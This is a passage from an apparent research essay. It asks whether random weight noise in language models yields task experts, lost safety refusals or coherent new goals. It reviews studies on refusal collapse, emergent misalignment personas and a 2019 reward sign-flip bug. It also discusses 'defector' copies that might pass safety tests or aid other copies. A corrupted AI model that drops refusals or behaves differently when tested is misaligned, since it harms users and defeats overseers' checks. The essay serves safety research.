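which Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give as Fisher's result for large n. Very short steps help almost half the time, because about half of all directions lead slightly closer to the optimum. Long steps rarely help. Organisms near the optimum almost always suffer from large mutations, as *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* points out.

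To apply the model to a network, treat each weight as a trait. With 7 billion weights and a noise scale of 0.005, r is about 418 and r√n ÷ 2 is 17.5 million, so

P = 1 − Φ(17.5 million ÷ d).

A 16% chance of improvement requires d, the distance to the optimum, to be 17.5 million. If typical weights are 0.02, the model is only about 1,673 away from a network whose weights are all zero. The optimum would have to be some ten thousand times farther away than that network. If the optimum were also 1,673 away, the chance of improvement would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 24 million.

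One of the smallest bit flips, which moves the network by 0.00012, would help 49.9% of the time at the same distance from the optimum, but by far too little for any test to detect. Fisher's model predicts practically no improvements from adding noise to all the weights.

### Gan and Isola's task experts

Gan and Isola tested this kind of noise on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 500 noisy copies of each model with σ = 0.005 and compared them with the original on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. None of the smallest model's copies matched or beat the original on GSM8K, but 8% did on Countdown. For the largest model, 64% did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. The share also grew with model size when they counted only copies that beat the original by a minimum margin, such as 5%.

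The growth with model size may partly reflect the choice of noise. Every model received noise of the same absolute size, and larger models tolerate larger changes to their weights, so a noise scale of 0.005 could ruin a small model and leave a large one intact. With noise of 0.001 to 0.003, Gan and Isola raised even the smallest model's GSM8K score from 39.9% to 54.1%, although this took 50 selected copies voting on each answer.

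They also asked whether the same copies did well at everything. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, covering maths, coding, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order, and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two tasks).

D is 0 if every task produces the same ranking, and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. D rose steadily with model size, and the copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others. Gan and Isola conclude that the original model is a generalist and the nearby copies are specialists.

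The rankings are weaker evidence for specialists than they seem, because chance variation in the scores also makes the rankings on different tasks unrelated. In small models, the noise may damage some copies much more than others, so the same copies do badly on every task and D is low. D could then rise with model size simply because the noise does less of this general damage to larger models.

### Formatting, voting and luck

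A model can score higher without getting better at the task. Gan and Isola tested this on 1,319 GSM8K questions, using a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and a checker that accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker. A vote among the 50 best of 3,000 noisy copies got 86.7% of the questions right. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had already found the right number but presented it in the wrong format. On another 12.3%, the vote corrected a wrong number. About three-fifths of the gain therefore came from formatting.

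Voting corrects many mistakes by itself, so even the other two-fifths may not come from better copies. A corrupted copy normally works alone and would not benefit from voting. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then tried to obtain them without changing any weights. For each version of the model, they added a fixed random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary, so that the version slightly favoured some tokens over others. They again chose 50 of 5,000 versions and let them vote. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those with weight noise in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

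On Countdown, for example, the open model OLMo-3-7B scored 66.6% by itself. A vote among noisy copies scored 91.8%, and a vote among versions with altered token scores scored 91.6%. But a vote among 50 answers sampled from the unaltered model scored 92.0%, so voting explains the whole gain in this case.

The single noisy copies were much less impressive. Dufour and colleagues found that the best one beat the original by 11 percentage points on the questions they had used to choose it, but by only 2.4 on new ones. Choosing copies for their high scores hardly helped. On 200 new questions, the original scored 67.7%, randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4%, and the selected copies averaged 69.7%.

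Luck can account for most of the 11 points. In related tests on 200 questions, the copies' scores had a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points. The highest of several thousand random scores is usually about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top copy would score 7 to 10 points above average even if all the copies were equally good.

Some of the "improved" models had learned nothing useful. On one of the seven tasks, sorting chemical reactions into ten classes, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 6.3% to 31.9%, both with weight noise and with altered token scores. A program that always named the most common class would get the same score.

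Fisher's prediction sometimes holds, too. Evolution strategies are a training method that makes many noisy copies of a model, scores them, and moves the model towards the better ones. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that all the copies can score worse than their parent while the parent keeps improving. In Fisher's terms, every copy incurs the penalty r², but some move slightly towards the optimum and lose less. Averaging the steps, with more weight on the better copies, cancels most of the sideways movement and keeps the movement towards the optimum. Accidental corruption involves no such averaging, so every copy in a corrupted population could be worse than its parent.

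### A search across 18 models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, used a stricter test to guard against lucky scores. For each of 18 models, they made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise scales adjusted to that model. They scored every copy on 32 questions, then retested the best 20 on 64 new ones. They counted a copy as a task expert only if it still wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 percentage points on the new questions.

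Twelve of the 18 models had noisy copies that qualified as experts on GSM8K. On average, 20% of the retested copies qualified, but the share varied greatly between models. It was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 12% for the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, and at most 3% for ten of the models. These percentages cover only the 20 best copies, so the share of experts among all noisy copies could be far lower.

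A large model therefore does not necessarily have many experts, although a model that already solves nearly every problem has little room to gain 10 points. Formatting may also have contributed to the result for Qwen2.5-3B, since it accounted for most of the gain when Gan and Isola tested a model of the same family and size.

Gröger and colleagues then looked for nine other behaviours:

- answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points
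- copying the input, returning its last word, or echoing it under a certain condition
- applying a letter cipher or looking words up in an arbitrary table

Only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour produced an expert, and all 12 involved bullet points, copying or conditional echoing. No model produced an expert in French, pirate talk or grumpy criticism, even though the search covered almost 16,000 noisy copies for each behaviour.

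Their explanation is that some behaviours are easier to hit by chance. To measure this, they trained one list of numbers per layer that produced the behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. They then made this shift stronger or weaker, rotated it away from its trained direction, and recorded how much of the behaviour remained. A behaviour has a wide region if it survives many of these changes. This region surrounds a trained behaviour, unlike the stable region, which surrounds the original model. The search found experts for none of the combinations in the quarter with the narrowest regions, 3% in the second quarter, 10% in the third, and 17% in the quarter with the widest regions.

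French, pirate talk and grumpy criticism had the narrowest regions, but the scoring also put them at a disadvantage. A noisy copy counted as an expert only if it gained at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with the shift gained 0.89 for bullet points and only 0.19 for the grumpy critic, so a copy could qualify with 11% of the trained gain for bullet points but needed more than half of it for the critic. The count may have missed some copies that were only weakly grumpy.

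### Why Fisher's prediction failed

Fisher's model treats every dimension as equally important, but a trained network has a few steep directions among billions of nearly flat ones. Its behaviour on a task therefore depends on far fewer directions than it has weights. Gan and Isola cite an experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 numbers. Movement in a direction that doesn't affect the task should not count towards r or n.

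If only k directions matter, noise moves the model by about σ√k within them, and the probability of improvement becomes 1 − Φ(σk / (2d)), where d is the distance to the best setting. The table uses σ = 0.005 and an invented value of d = 10.

| Directions that matter | Chance that the noise helps |
|---|---|
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | practically zero |
| 7 billion | practically zero |

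Similarly, in Fisher's model of biological evolution, complex organisms adapt more slowly because each mutation disturbs all their traits. According to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, this slowdown is smaller when an organism is modular, meaning that each mutation affects only some of its traits.

When few directions matter, improvements are frequent but not necessarily large. The noise typically moves the model by only 0.005 in any one direction, or 0.05% of a distance of 10. A random change can therefore produce a large gain only if a much better setting is very close in the directions that matter. Formatting is a good example, because a slight change in the model's output probabilities can make it put the answer in the right place every time.

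The original must also have room to improve. Pre-training lowers the average error over a wide variety of text, and a model that is best on average need not be best at maths. Gan and Isola reproduced this in a small network that predicted the next value of a curve. They pre-trained one version on straight lines, waves, steps and other curves, and another on straight lines only. On a straight-line test, some noisy copies of the first version did better than the original. The second version was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it. A network with no pre-training did not produce useful copies either.

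These two changes still don't explain everything. Fisher's formula never gives a probability above 50%, however few directions matter, yet 64% of the noisy copies of the largest Qwen2.5 model did at least as well as the original on GSM8K. That figure includes ties, and the original may have been slightly unlucky on the test questions, which would make its score easier for every copy to match. Gan and Isola suggest instead that large models sit in a valley of the accuracy landscape, where changing the weights in many directions improves accuracy. That would contradict Fisher's assumption that performance falls with distance from a single peak.

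### Existing abilities and new aims

There is good evidence that the abilities of task experts come mostly from the original model. In the experiment with curves, noisy copies of a network pre-trained on varied curves continued the test line in many ways that resembled its training curves, so the noise changed which of these patterns the network followed.

Gröger and colleagues provide stronger evidence from training. They trained a shift that adds the same numbers to a model's internal activity for every question, so it cannot contain the answers to particular questions. Any difference between two answers must come from calculations the original network can already do. Yet across 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. A standard training method whose effect can vary with the input reached 74.5%.

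They also tested whether a shift could teach a model something new. They invented six rules for assigning lists of made-up words to one of three answers, and checked whether a simple formula could predict the right answer from the unaltered model's internal activity. With the shift, the model learned only the rules whose answers the formula could predict, such as those based on the first letter or the number of words. On the others, such as counting vowels, its accuracy stayed close to chance.

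These results apply only partly to random noise, because it is less restricted than a shift. On GSM8K, the problems newly solved by experts and those newly solved by a trained shift overlapped 1.36 times as much as expected by chance. A shift trained to imitate the experts' answers kept 48% of their improvement. The rest may depend on changes that vary from question to question.

The effect of noise also depends on its size. Dufour and colleagues estimated how noise changes token scores by assuming that each score changes in proportion to the noise. This estimate predicted 90% of the changes in OLMo-3-7B's preferred token at σ = 0.001, 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Small noise therefore mainly adjusts the original model's preferences in proportion to the noise, but much of the effect is more complicated at σ = 0.005, the level Gan and Isola used to count improvements.

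None of these experiments tested for new aims, for example by comparing what a noisy copy and the original would each pursue in a long task. A copy that solves more maths problems is still doing what the user asked. Gan and Isola suggest there could be dense groups of models with different personalities, but their closest example concerns style. Noisy copies of an image generator differed in how blue or yellow their pictures were.

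The pirate and the grumpy critic are closer to a change of character, but random noise never produced either strongly enough to count. Both are still ways of speaking, and a model that talks like a pirate can give honest, useful advice. The abundance of maths experts is a serious objection to the idea that coherent goal change is rare, but only if random changes produce new goals as easily as they improve maths scores.

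## Lost refusals in a model that still writes fluently

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Random noise in the weights can remove these refusals while the model still writes normal sentences. Of all the results from the noise experiments, this looks most like a change of goals, but there is little evidence that the altered models are also capable.

### Refusals under random noise

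Peng and colleagues were the first to study how random weight changes affect refusals. They tested four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) on 80 harmful requests. They moved each model's weights in random directions, by up to half the size of the weights, and counted how many requests the model answered without refusing.

Before any noise was added, the four models failed to refuse 0.2% to 2.5% of a longer list of 520 requests. They kept refusing under moderate noise, then stopped abruptly at a noise level that differed between models. The pattern was similar with a second set of requests, and when Llama Guard 2, a language model, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 kept refusing under more noise than the 7-billion-weight version.

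Noise sometimes made a model safer. Attackers had written six prompts to trick the intact Llama 2, and four worked in this experiment. Some noisy copies resisted these prompts much better, probably because the attackers had tuned the prompts to one exact set of weights.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to newer Llama and Qwen models, using 100 random directions. They averaged each model's safety score (100 is best) over a range of noise levels. Training on harmless examples lowered the average from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama. Choosing the examples more carefully prevented much of the loss. A customised copy may therefore lose its refusals after a smaller mutation than the original would.

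### How capable were the fluent copies?

The evidence for fluency comes from an appendix and covers only one version of Llama 2, with its weights moved along one random direction. The model's perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts stayed low until the noise exceeded 40% of the size of the weights. Peng and colleagues also printed answers from five points along this line. Negative percentages mean they moved the weights the opposite way.

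| Noise | Adding up two years of spending | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | gibberish | gibberish |
| −25% | right answer | fluent, no refusal |
| 0% | right answer | refusal |
| +25% | called the question unclear | refusal |
| +50% | gibberish | gibberish |

The copy at −25% no longer refused a request that the original model refused, but it could still do the sum. The copy at +25% still refused the request but had trouble with the sum, so noise can damage either behaviour first.

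However, solving one easy sum is little evidence of skill, and low perplexity shows only that text is predictable. Even the harmful answer at −25% began with vague advice about identifying an organisation's needs, which would hardly help anyone do damage. The experiment shows that a copy can lose refusals before it loses grammar, but it doesn't show that such a copy can remain as capable as the original.

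### Gibberish counted as compliance

Peng and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases typical of refusals. An answer without such a phrase counted as compliance, even if it was meaningless. The search also miscounted some answers as refusals, because a version of Llama 2 without safety training sometimes repeated its instructions, which contained similar phrases.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, scored the same answers in three ways. They searched the start of each answer for refusal phrases, used Llama Guard 3 to check whether the answer was unsafe, and used a HarmBench classifier to judge whether it did what the harmful request asked. They also measured perplexity and average accuracy on 11 skill tests. The last three columns give the share of harmful requests that each method counted as failures.

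| Model and change | Perplexity | Skill | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard 3 | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, intact | 8.3 | 67.8% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3, weight noise at level 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 16.3% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3, weight noise at level 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 28.3% | 22.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2, intact | 7.6 | 68.4% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2, weight noise at level 2 | 22.1 | 59.6% | 39.9% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
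| Qwen2, crudely compressed | 3,232 | 31.3% | 100% | 72.3% | 0% |

The compressed Qwen2 model's perplexity shows that it was ruined. The phrase search still counted every answer as compliance, while HarmBench found none that carried out a request. Llama Guard 3 labelled nearly three-quarters of the answers unsafe, so the similar results Peng and colleagues got with Llama Guard 2 do not rule out the same mistake. Part of the collapse they found at high noise must come from gibberish answers, including at both ends of the line in the appendix.

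Weight noise also removed refusals gradually in these tests. At level 2, Llama 3 had lost about an eighth of its skill score, but it carried out only 6 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Qwen2 carried out fewer than before. The noise may have been too weak to cause a sudden loss of refusals. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit of their noise levels, so we can't compare them with those in the other experiments.

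Llama 3 was also given extra safety training and tested with stronger noise. Between noise levels 2 and 3, the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe rose from 10.7% to 38.0%, while the HarmBench share fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.3%. The model was writing more text that looked unsafe without becoming more useful to someone with a harmful request.

Adding noise to Llama 3's activations damaged its refusals more than adding noise to its weights. Activation noise strong enough to reduce the skill score to 56.9% raised the HarmBench failure rate to 25.7%. However, a copy of the model would not inherit activation noise.

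### Why capability declined gradually in one study and stayed flat in another

Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2's scores in algebra, US history and foreign policy changed gradually as its weights moved in a random direction. They concluded that only safety had a flat region with an abrupt edge. Chen and colleagues later found flat regions for maths, coding and general knowledge too.

The scoring may explain part of the difference. Multiple-choice exams like the one Peng and colleagues used often rely on likelihood scores, which decline smoothly even where written answers stay right.

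The tests were also small. The algebra test has only 100 questions, so a score of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Llama 2 scored highest in algebra at 20% noise, which could easily be luck. With this much uncertainty, we can't tell whether scores stay flat over a range of noise levels or decline slowly.

The margins between right and wrong answers could matter as well. Exam questions vary in difficulty, so noise should overturn a few answers at a time, whereas refusing is much the same decision for all 80 requests. If the margin for refusing is large and similar each time, nearly all the refusals will persist under moderate noise and then fail together as the noise increases. The older Llama 2 probably had small margins on many exam questions, which would make its scores decline early. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

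The order in which abilities fail also depends on the model. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, the stable region for safety was as wide as that for general knowledge and wider than that for coding. These models should therefore lose much of their coding ability before they lose their refusals. The safety region was much narrower in a Mistral model, so a copy that keeps its skills but no longer refuses is more likely to come from a model like that.

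### Are refusals more fragile in some directions?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a safety behaviour that depends on d steep directions in the space of a model's n weights. A step in a random direction has only about d/n of its squared length along those directions, which is one part in 7 million for 1,000 steep directions and 7 billion weights. The paper also cites an experiment in which modifying a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while modifying random samples of 3% had almost no effect.

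This seems to conflict with the collapse that Peng and colleagues found in random directions, but the length of the step resolves the conflict. For a small random step of length η, the expected loss of safety is about

η² × T ÷ 2n,

where T adds up how sharply the loss curves in every direction. For weight noise, η is about σ√n, so the expected loss is σ² × T ÷ 2, and n cancels out. Having billions of weights therefore makes a single small bit flip almost harmless to refusals, but gives no such protection against noise in every weight.

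Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the curvature for refusals and for science questions in a model before safety training. The steepest direction in each part of the model accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Safety training reduced the curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers, which may help explain why refusals survive moderate noise.

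Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, moved Llama 2's weights in two non-random directions. The model stayed safe over long distances in the direction of its safety training, but quickly became unsafe in the direction of training on harmful examples. They attribute the danger to moving at right angles to the safety direction. That explanation is doubtful, because they found that random directions were also within half a degree of a right angle. Models tolerate a good deal of movement in random directions, so something more specific about the harmful direction must matter.

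Other evidence suggests that no part of weight space is reserved for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models and found that the directions that most affected safety also strongly affected useful skills. Filtering these directions out of an update from mixed training data made the model less harmful but also worse at maths.

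*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that copying weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training transferred refusals, mostly through one of the two main kinds of layer. But copying more of these weights did not always produce more refusals, so the combined effect of damage in several places may be hard to predict from the effect of damage in each place alone.

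These results are compatible if refusals depend on a few steep directions that useful skills also depend on. Random noise cannot be aimed to affect only refusals, so it will usually reduce skill too, as it did in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

### A lost restraint or a new aim?

The copy of Llama 2 that answered a harmful request also added up a company's spending correctly. It still answered the user's questions but no longer refused dangerous ones. It arguably meets the first of the four conditions for a goal-changed model, kept capability, but there is no evidence that it favours new outcomes across situations or plans to bring them about.

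Removing a restraint is also a simpler change than adding an aim. A model has usually learned to continue almost any text before safety training teaches it to refuse some requests, so noise only has to weaken the refusals enough for the older behaviour to return. Guo and colleagues saw something similar after brief training on harmless examples. The model's internal activity still contained a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the failure rate without changing any weights. Their experiment used training instead of random noise, so damage from noise may be harder to reverse.

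A model trained to avoid harm arguably has harmlessness as one of its goals, so losing it would change what the model pursues overall. For example, an agent that no longer gives weight to harm might choose a destructive method for an innocent task. Testing this would require long tasks in which nobody asks for anything harmful. None of these experiments included such tasks, so they can't rule out a wider change in the copies' behaviour, but they do show that losing refusals is not enough to demonstrate one.

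Many different random changes can remove a restraint, but storage errors may not do so often. By the earlier comparison of distances, an 8-bit model with 7 billion weights would need about 100 million random flips to move as far as it would with 25% noise. A few flips in sensitive places might be enough, but none of these experiments measured refusals after random bit flips.

For someone harmed by a model's advice, it makes little difference whether the model had a new aim or had lost a restraint. Suppose a million copies each handle 1,000 requests a day, one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and one copy in 1,000 has stopped refusing. The damaged copies would together receive about 100 dangerous requests a day. If they were still competent, they could do serious harm without any goal of their own. They might also help a defecting copy, since if they no longer refuse dangerous requests from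 people, they may not refuse them from other copies.

The distinction matters more for detection. A copy that has only lost its refusals should fail a short test with harmful requests, because the damage doesn't make it behave differently when it is being tested. A defector might pass the same test, so passing is only weak evidence that a copy shares the original's goals.

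## The argument that coherent goal change is rare

Nobody has counted defectors among randomly corrupted models, so the case that they are rare rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A trained model's goals are spread over many weights.
2. A coherent new goal therefore requires coordinated changes to many weights.
3. Random changes are rarely coordinated.
4. Random changes large enough to produce a new goal by luck usually destroy the model's abilities too.

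If all four are true, a random mutation will nearly always either leave a model's goals unchanged or ruin the model. But similar reasoning implied that random noise would almost never make a model better at maths, and it often does.

### Goals stored as a formula

The goal would not be spread out in an AI that stored it as a formula in one place. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines developers who write a function V that scores every outcome exactly as humans value it, then build an AI that maximises V. An AI that maximises −V is almost the same program, but it would pursue the worst outcomes. In a badly designed system, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit could turn the first AI into the second.

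One patch is to maximise V + W, where W gives the lowest score to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular code on it. If the sign of the total flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper instead of tormenting anyone. Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail because an AI able to redesign itself would remove W, since W is the only reason the paper might ever appear. It would also fail if the error flipped only V. A deeper solution is never to store a complete description of human values, so that reversing the formula cannot pick out the outcomes people fear most.

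Reversing even a stored formula may take more than one bit flip. If the formula is a weighted sum, U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …, flipping the sign of w₁ reverses only the first term. A single flip can reverse the whole sum only if it changes the sign of a number that multiplies every term. If a file of 7 billion 16-bit weights contained one such number, a random flip would have a 1 in 112 billion chance of hitting its sign bit.

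The reversed AI might not be competent either. If it searches for the plan with the best score, it should plan just as well after the reversal. But if it uses the same scores to decide which intermediate steps, such as learning something useful, are worthwhile, it would start avoiding those steps and become ineffective.

Language models contain no such formula. The closest thing is a reward model, a separate network that scores a language model's answers during training. Its last layer typically multiplies each of a few thousand numbers by its own weight and adds up the products, so reversing the score means reversing the sign of every weight. But if compression gave all the weights in that layer one shared floating-point scale, flipping the scale's sign bit would reverse every score.

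### The sign error of 2019

A sign error has already produced a consistently bad model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, describes training the early language model GPT-2 to write text that people rated highly. The training program tried to maximise

r − β × KL,

where r is the reward model's score, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and β sets how heavily the program penalises that divergence. The penalty keeps the text natural.

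*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The program in effect maximised −r − β × KL, which favoured the text people liked least while keeping it natural. The researchers had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

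The case shows that a network can remain fluent when its objective is reversed, but the error was in the training program, not in the weights of a finished model. Training then made coordinated changes to the weights, repeatedly adjusting them towards the reversed objective over about two million episodes in which GPT-2 wrote something and received a score. Flipping one bit of the finished GPT-2 would not have had the same effect.

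A more recent reversal also came from training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers about one subject, with the harmful answer marked as better, reversed its preferences in seven other subjects. The same data had a less complete effect on the reward model's base language model.

These cases limit the rest of the argument to copies whose training has finished. If copies keep learning after deployment, a single error in a stored reward could steer all their later training, and the rarity of coordinated random changes would not prevent this.

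### How concentrated are learned dispositions?

Some evidence suggests that a learned disposition can be easy to control even though many weights produce it. Researchers can steer a model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity while it runs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to strengthen this way, while steering often failed to make models follow rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel. The paper concluded that these kinds of misbehaviour have distinct representations inside the model.

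In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a representation in an intact Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once after instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once after instructions that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subjects and summarised the differences in each with four directions. The directions from different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

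Adding this pattern to the model's activity caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, while a random pattern of the same size had no such effect. A well-behaved model can therefore already contain a reckless character that shifting its activity in a few directions brings out, so a mutation would not have to build that character from nothing.

But even a few directions in the activity depend on many weights, because each direction in this model consists of 5,120 numbers and thousands of weights contribute to each number. Nadaf also tried to remove the misaligned disposition from trained models by editing their weights, and all three kinds of edit failed. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the pattern formed again inside the part of the activity that the edit had cleared. This supports the premise that goals are spread over many weights. But the evidence comes from a single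 model, and the misaligned answers were mostly short replies rather than the actions of an agent pursuing a goal.

### What coordination means

Suppose 10,000 weights each affect a disposition slightly, and moving any one of them by 0.001 in the right direction strengthens the disposition by one unit. Training that moves them all by that amount in the right direction adds 10,000 units. If the changes are the same size but their directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about √10,000, or 100 units. Random changes would have to be about 100 times larger to match training by luck.

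The training methods in these experiments often change weights in a coordinated way. Rao and colleagues used a rank-one update to make a model misaligned. Such an update changes the weight between input j and output k by aⱼ × bₖ. In a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, it changes 26 million weights using only 10,240 numbers. Weight noise would change each weight independently, and the changes would almost never form such a pattern.

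Nadaf compared the effects of training with those of random weight changes. For a set of questions, he found the direction in weight space that most increased the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. He then measured how closely other directions matched it by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192, about 6,600 times the 0.0000029 for a random direction. Random changes therefore line up poorly with a change in disposition. The first step on harmless chat had an even higher cosine than insecure code, 0.0233, so the measure does not separate harmful training from harmless training.

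### How far noise moves a model in one direction

Noise of scale σ moves a model only about σ along any single direction fixed in advance. If a model gains a new goal once it has moved t × σ along one particular direction, the chance that noise moves it that far is Φ(−t), which is 1 in 3.5 million for t = 5 and about 1 in 10²³ for t = 10.

A model could have many such directions, one for each possible new goal or each way of reaching it. If there are M directions, the chance of moving far enough along at least one is at most M × Φ(−t).

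| Distance to the new goal | One direction | At most, for 1,000 directions | At most, for a million directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1 in 740 | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,500 | 29% |
| 7σ | 1 in 780 billion | 1 in 780 million | 1 in 780,000 |
| 10σ | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

A million possible goals could make goal change common if they are 5σ away, but would make little practical difference at 10σ. Whether coherent goal change is rare therefore depends on how far away the nearest new goals are, which the number of weights alone does not determine.

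Chen and colleagues measured how far training moves a model's weights, but none of the trained models was known to have a new goal. The last column below shows their distances divided by 0.003, the noise scale they used as the size of the stable region.

| Change | Distance | In units of σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief training on harmful requests | 0.071 | 24 |
| Training on general instructions, small steps | 0.25 | 83 |
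| Training on general instructions, larger steps | 3.14 | about 1,050 |
| From Qwen2.5-7B to its version without chat training | 26 | about 8,700 |
| From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 | about 607,000 |

These distances, all far beyond 10σ, are the lengths of whole updates, and much of an update may be unrelated to the change of interest. If only 1% of an update of length 3.14 mattered for a new goal, noise would have to move the model about 10σ in the relevant direction instead of 1,050σ. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code lined up with misaligned answers five to seven times as well as the complete updates of three misaligned models did, so much of the length of those updates may have been unnecessary.

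### A lower bound that cannot prove rarity

A known goal-changed model would at least give a guaranteed minimum. Suppose someone has trained such a model at distance D from the original, and a share p of its noisy copies also count as goal-changed. A theorem that Chen and colleagues use to limit the harm from further training then implies that the share of goal-changed models among noisy copies of the original is at least

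Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The formula comes from the shape of goal-changed region that noisy copies of the original are least likely to land in. That region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the line between the two models. For a share p of the noisy copies of the goal-changed model to stay beyond the boundary, the boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p) × σ closer to the original than the goal-changed model is. Noisy copies of the original then have to move D − Φ⁻¹(p) × σ along the line to cross it, which happens with the probability in the formula.

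| Distance D | Minimum share for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| σ | 61% |
| 2σ | 24% |
| 3σ | 4% |
| 5σ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10σ | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 200σ | less than 1 in 10⁸⁵⁰⁰ |

At a distance of 5σ, at least one noisy copy in 10,000 would have changed goals, which would be alarming for a large population. At 200σ, this minimum is practically zero, too small to be useful. The true share could still be large, since the original might be surrounded by other goal-changed models that nobody has trained. The theorem also gives a maximum, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + D/σ), but for p = 0.9 this is always at least 90%.

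Lost refusals show that the guaranteed minimum can be far below the true share. The brief training on harmful requests taught Qwen2.5-7B to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", which quickly removed its refusals while its other scores stayed intact. At a distance of 24σ, the guaranteed minimum share of noisy copies that lose their refusals is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Yet ordinary random noise has removed refusals from other models of similar size, and at least one of those noisy copies could still do a simple sum.

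No published experiment gives a value of p for a goal-changed model either. Researchers could fairly easily measure this share for a model that narrow training had made misaligned, by adding noise to its weights and repeating the tests.

### Improvements looked just as improbable

The strongest objection to the argument is that it would also have ruled out the maths experts found by random noise. Training a model in mathematics takes many coordinated updates, and Qwen2.5-7B is about 607,000σ from its mathematical counterpart. That distance suggests that noise could not raise maths scores, but it did, even if part of the gain came from better formatting. Random noise doesn't have to reproduce a trained update, because any other setting with the same effect is enough.

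The width of the region around a behaviour therefore matters more than the distance to one trained example. Gröger and colleagues found that a trained shift typically kept at least half its effect when rotated by up to 50 degrees. But rotating the shift for one style or format towards the shift for another halved its effect after only 26 degrees.

Even with a 50-degree tolerance, a random shift is very unlikely to match the trained one, because the space has many dimensions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a shift for one layer has 1,536 numbers, and the chance that a random shift points within 50 degrees of the trained one is less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰.

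This calculation is also misleading. Gröger and colleagues compared the activity of 328 maths experts, all found by random noise, with the effect of a shift trained on the same maths problems. The median cosine was 0.23, or an angle of 77 degrees, so the experts had improved without coming close to the trained direction. The region around one trained solution therefore contained only a small part of the changes that improve maths performance.

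New goals could be easy for random noise to produce, like better maths scores, or hard, like talking as a pirate. Of the noisy copies that Gröger and colleagues retested, 20% qualified as experts in maths, but only 1.3% on average did in the nine other behaviours. Noise never produced the pirate or the grumpy critic, and a hostile or selfish character seems closer to those than to arithmetic.

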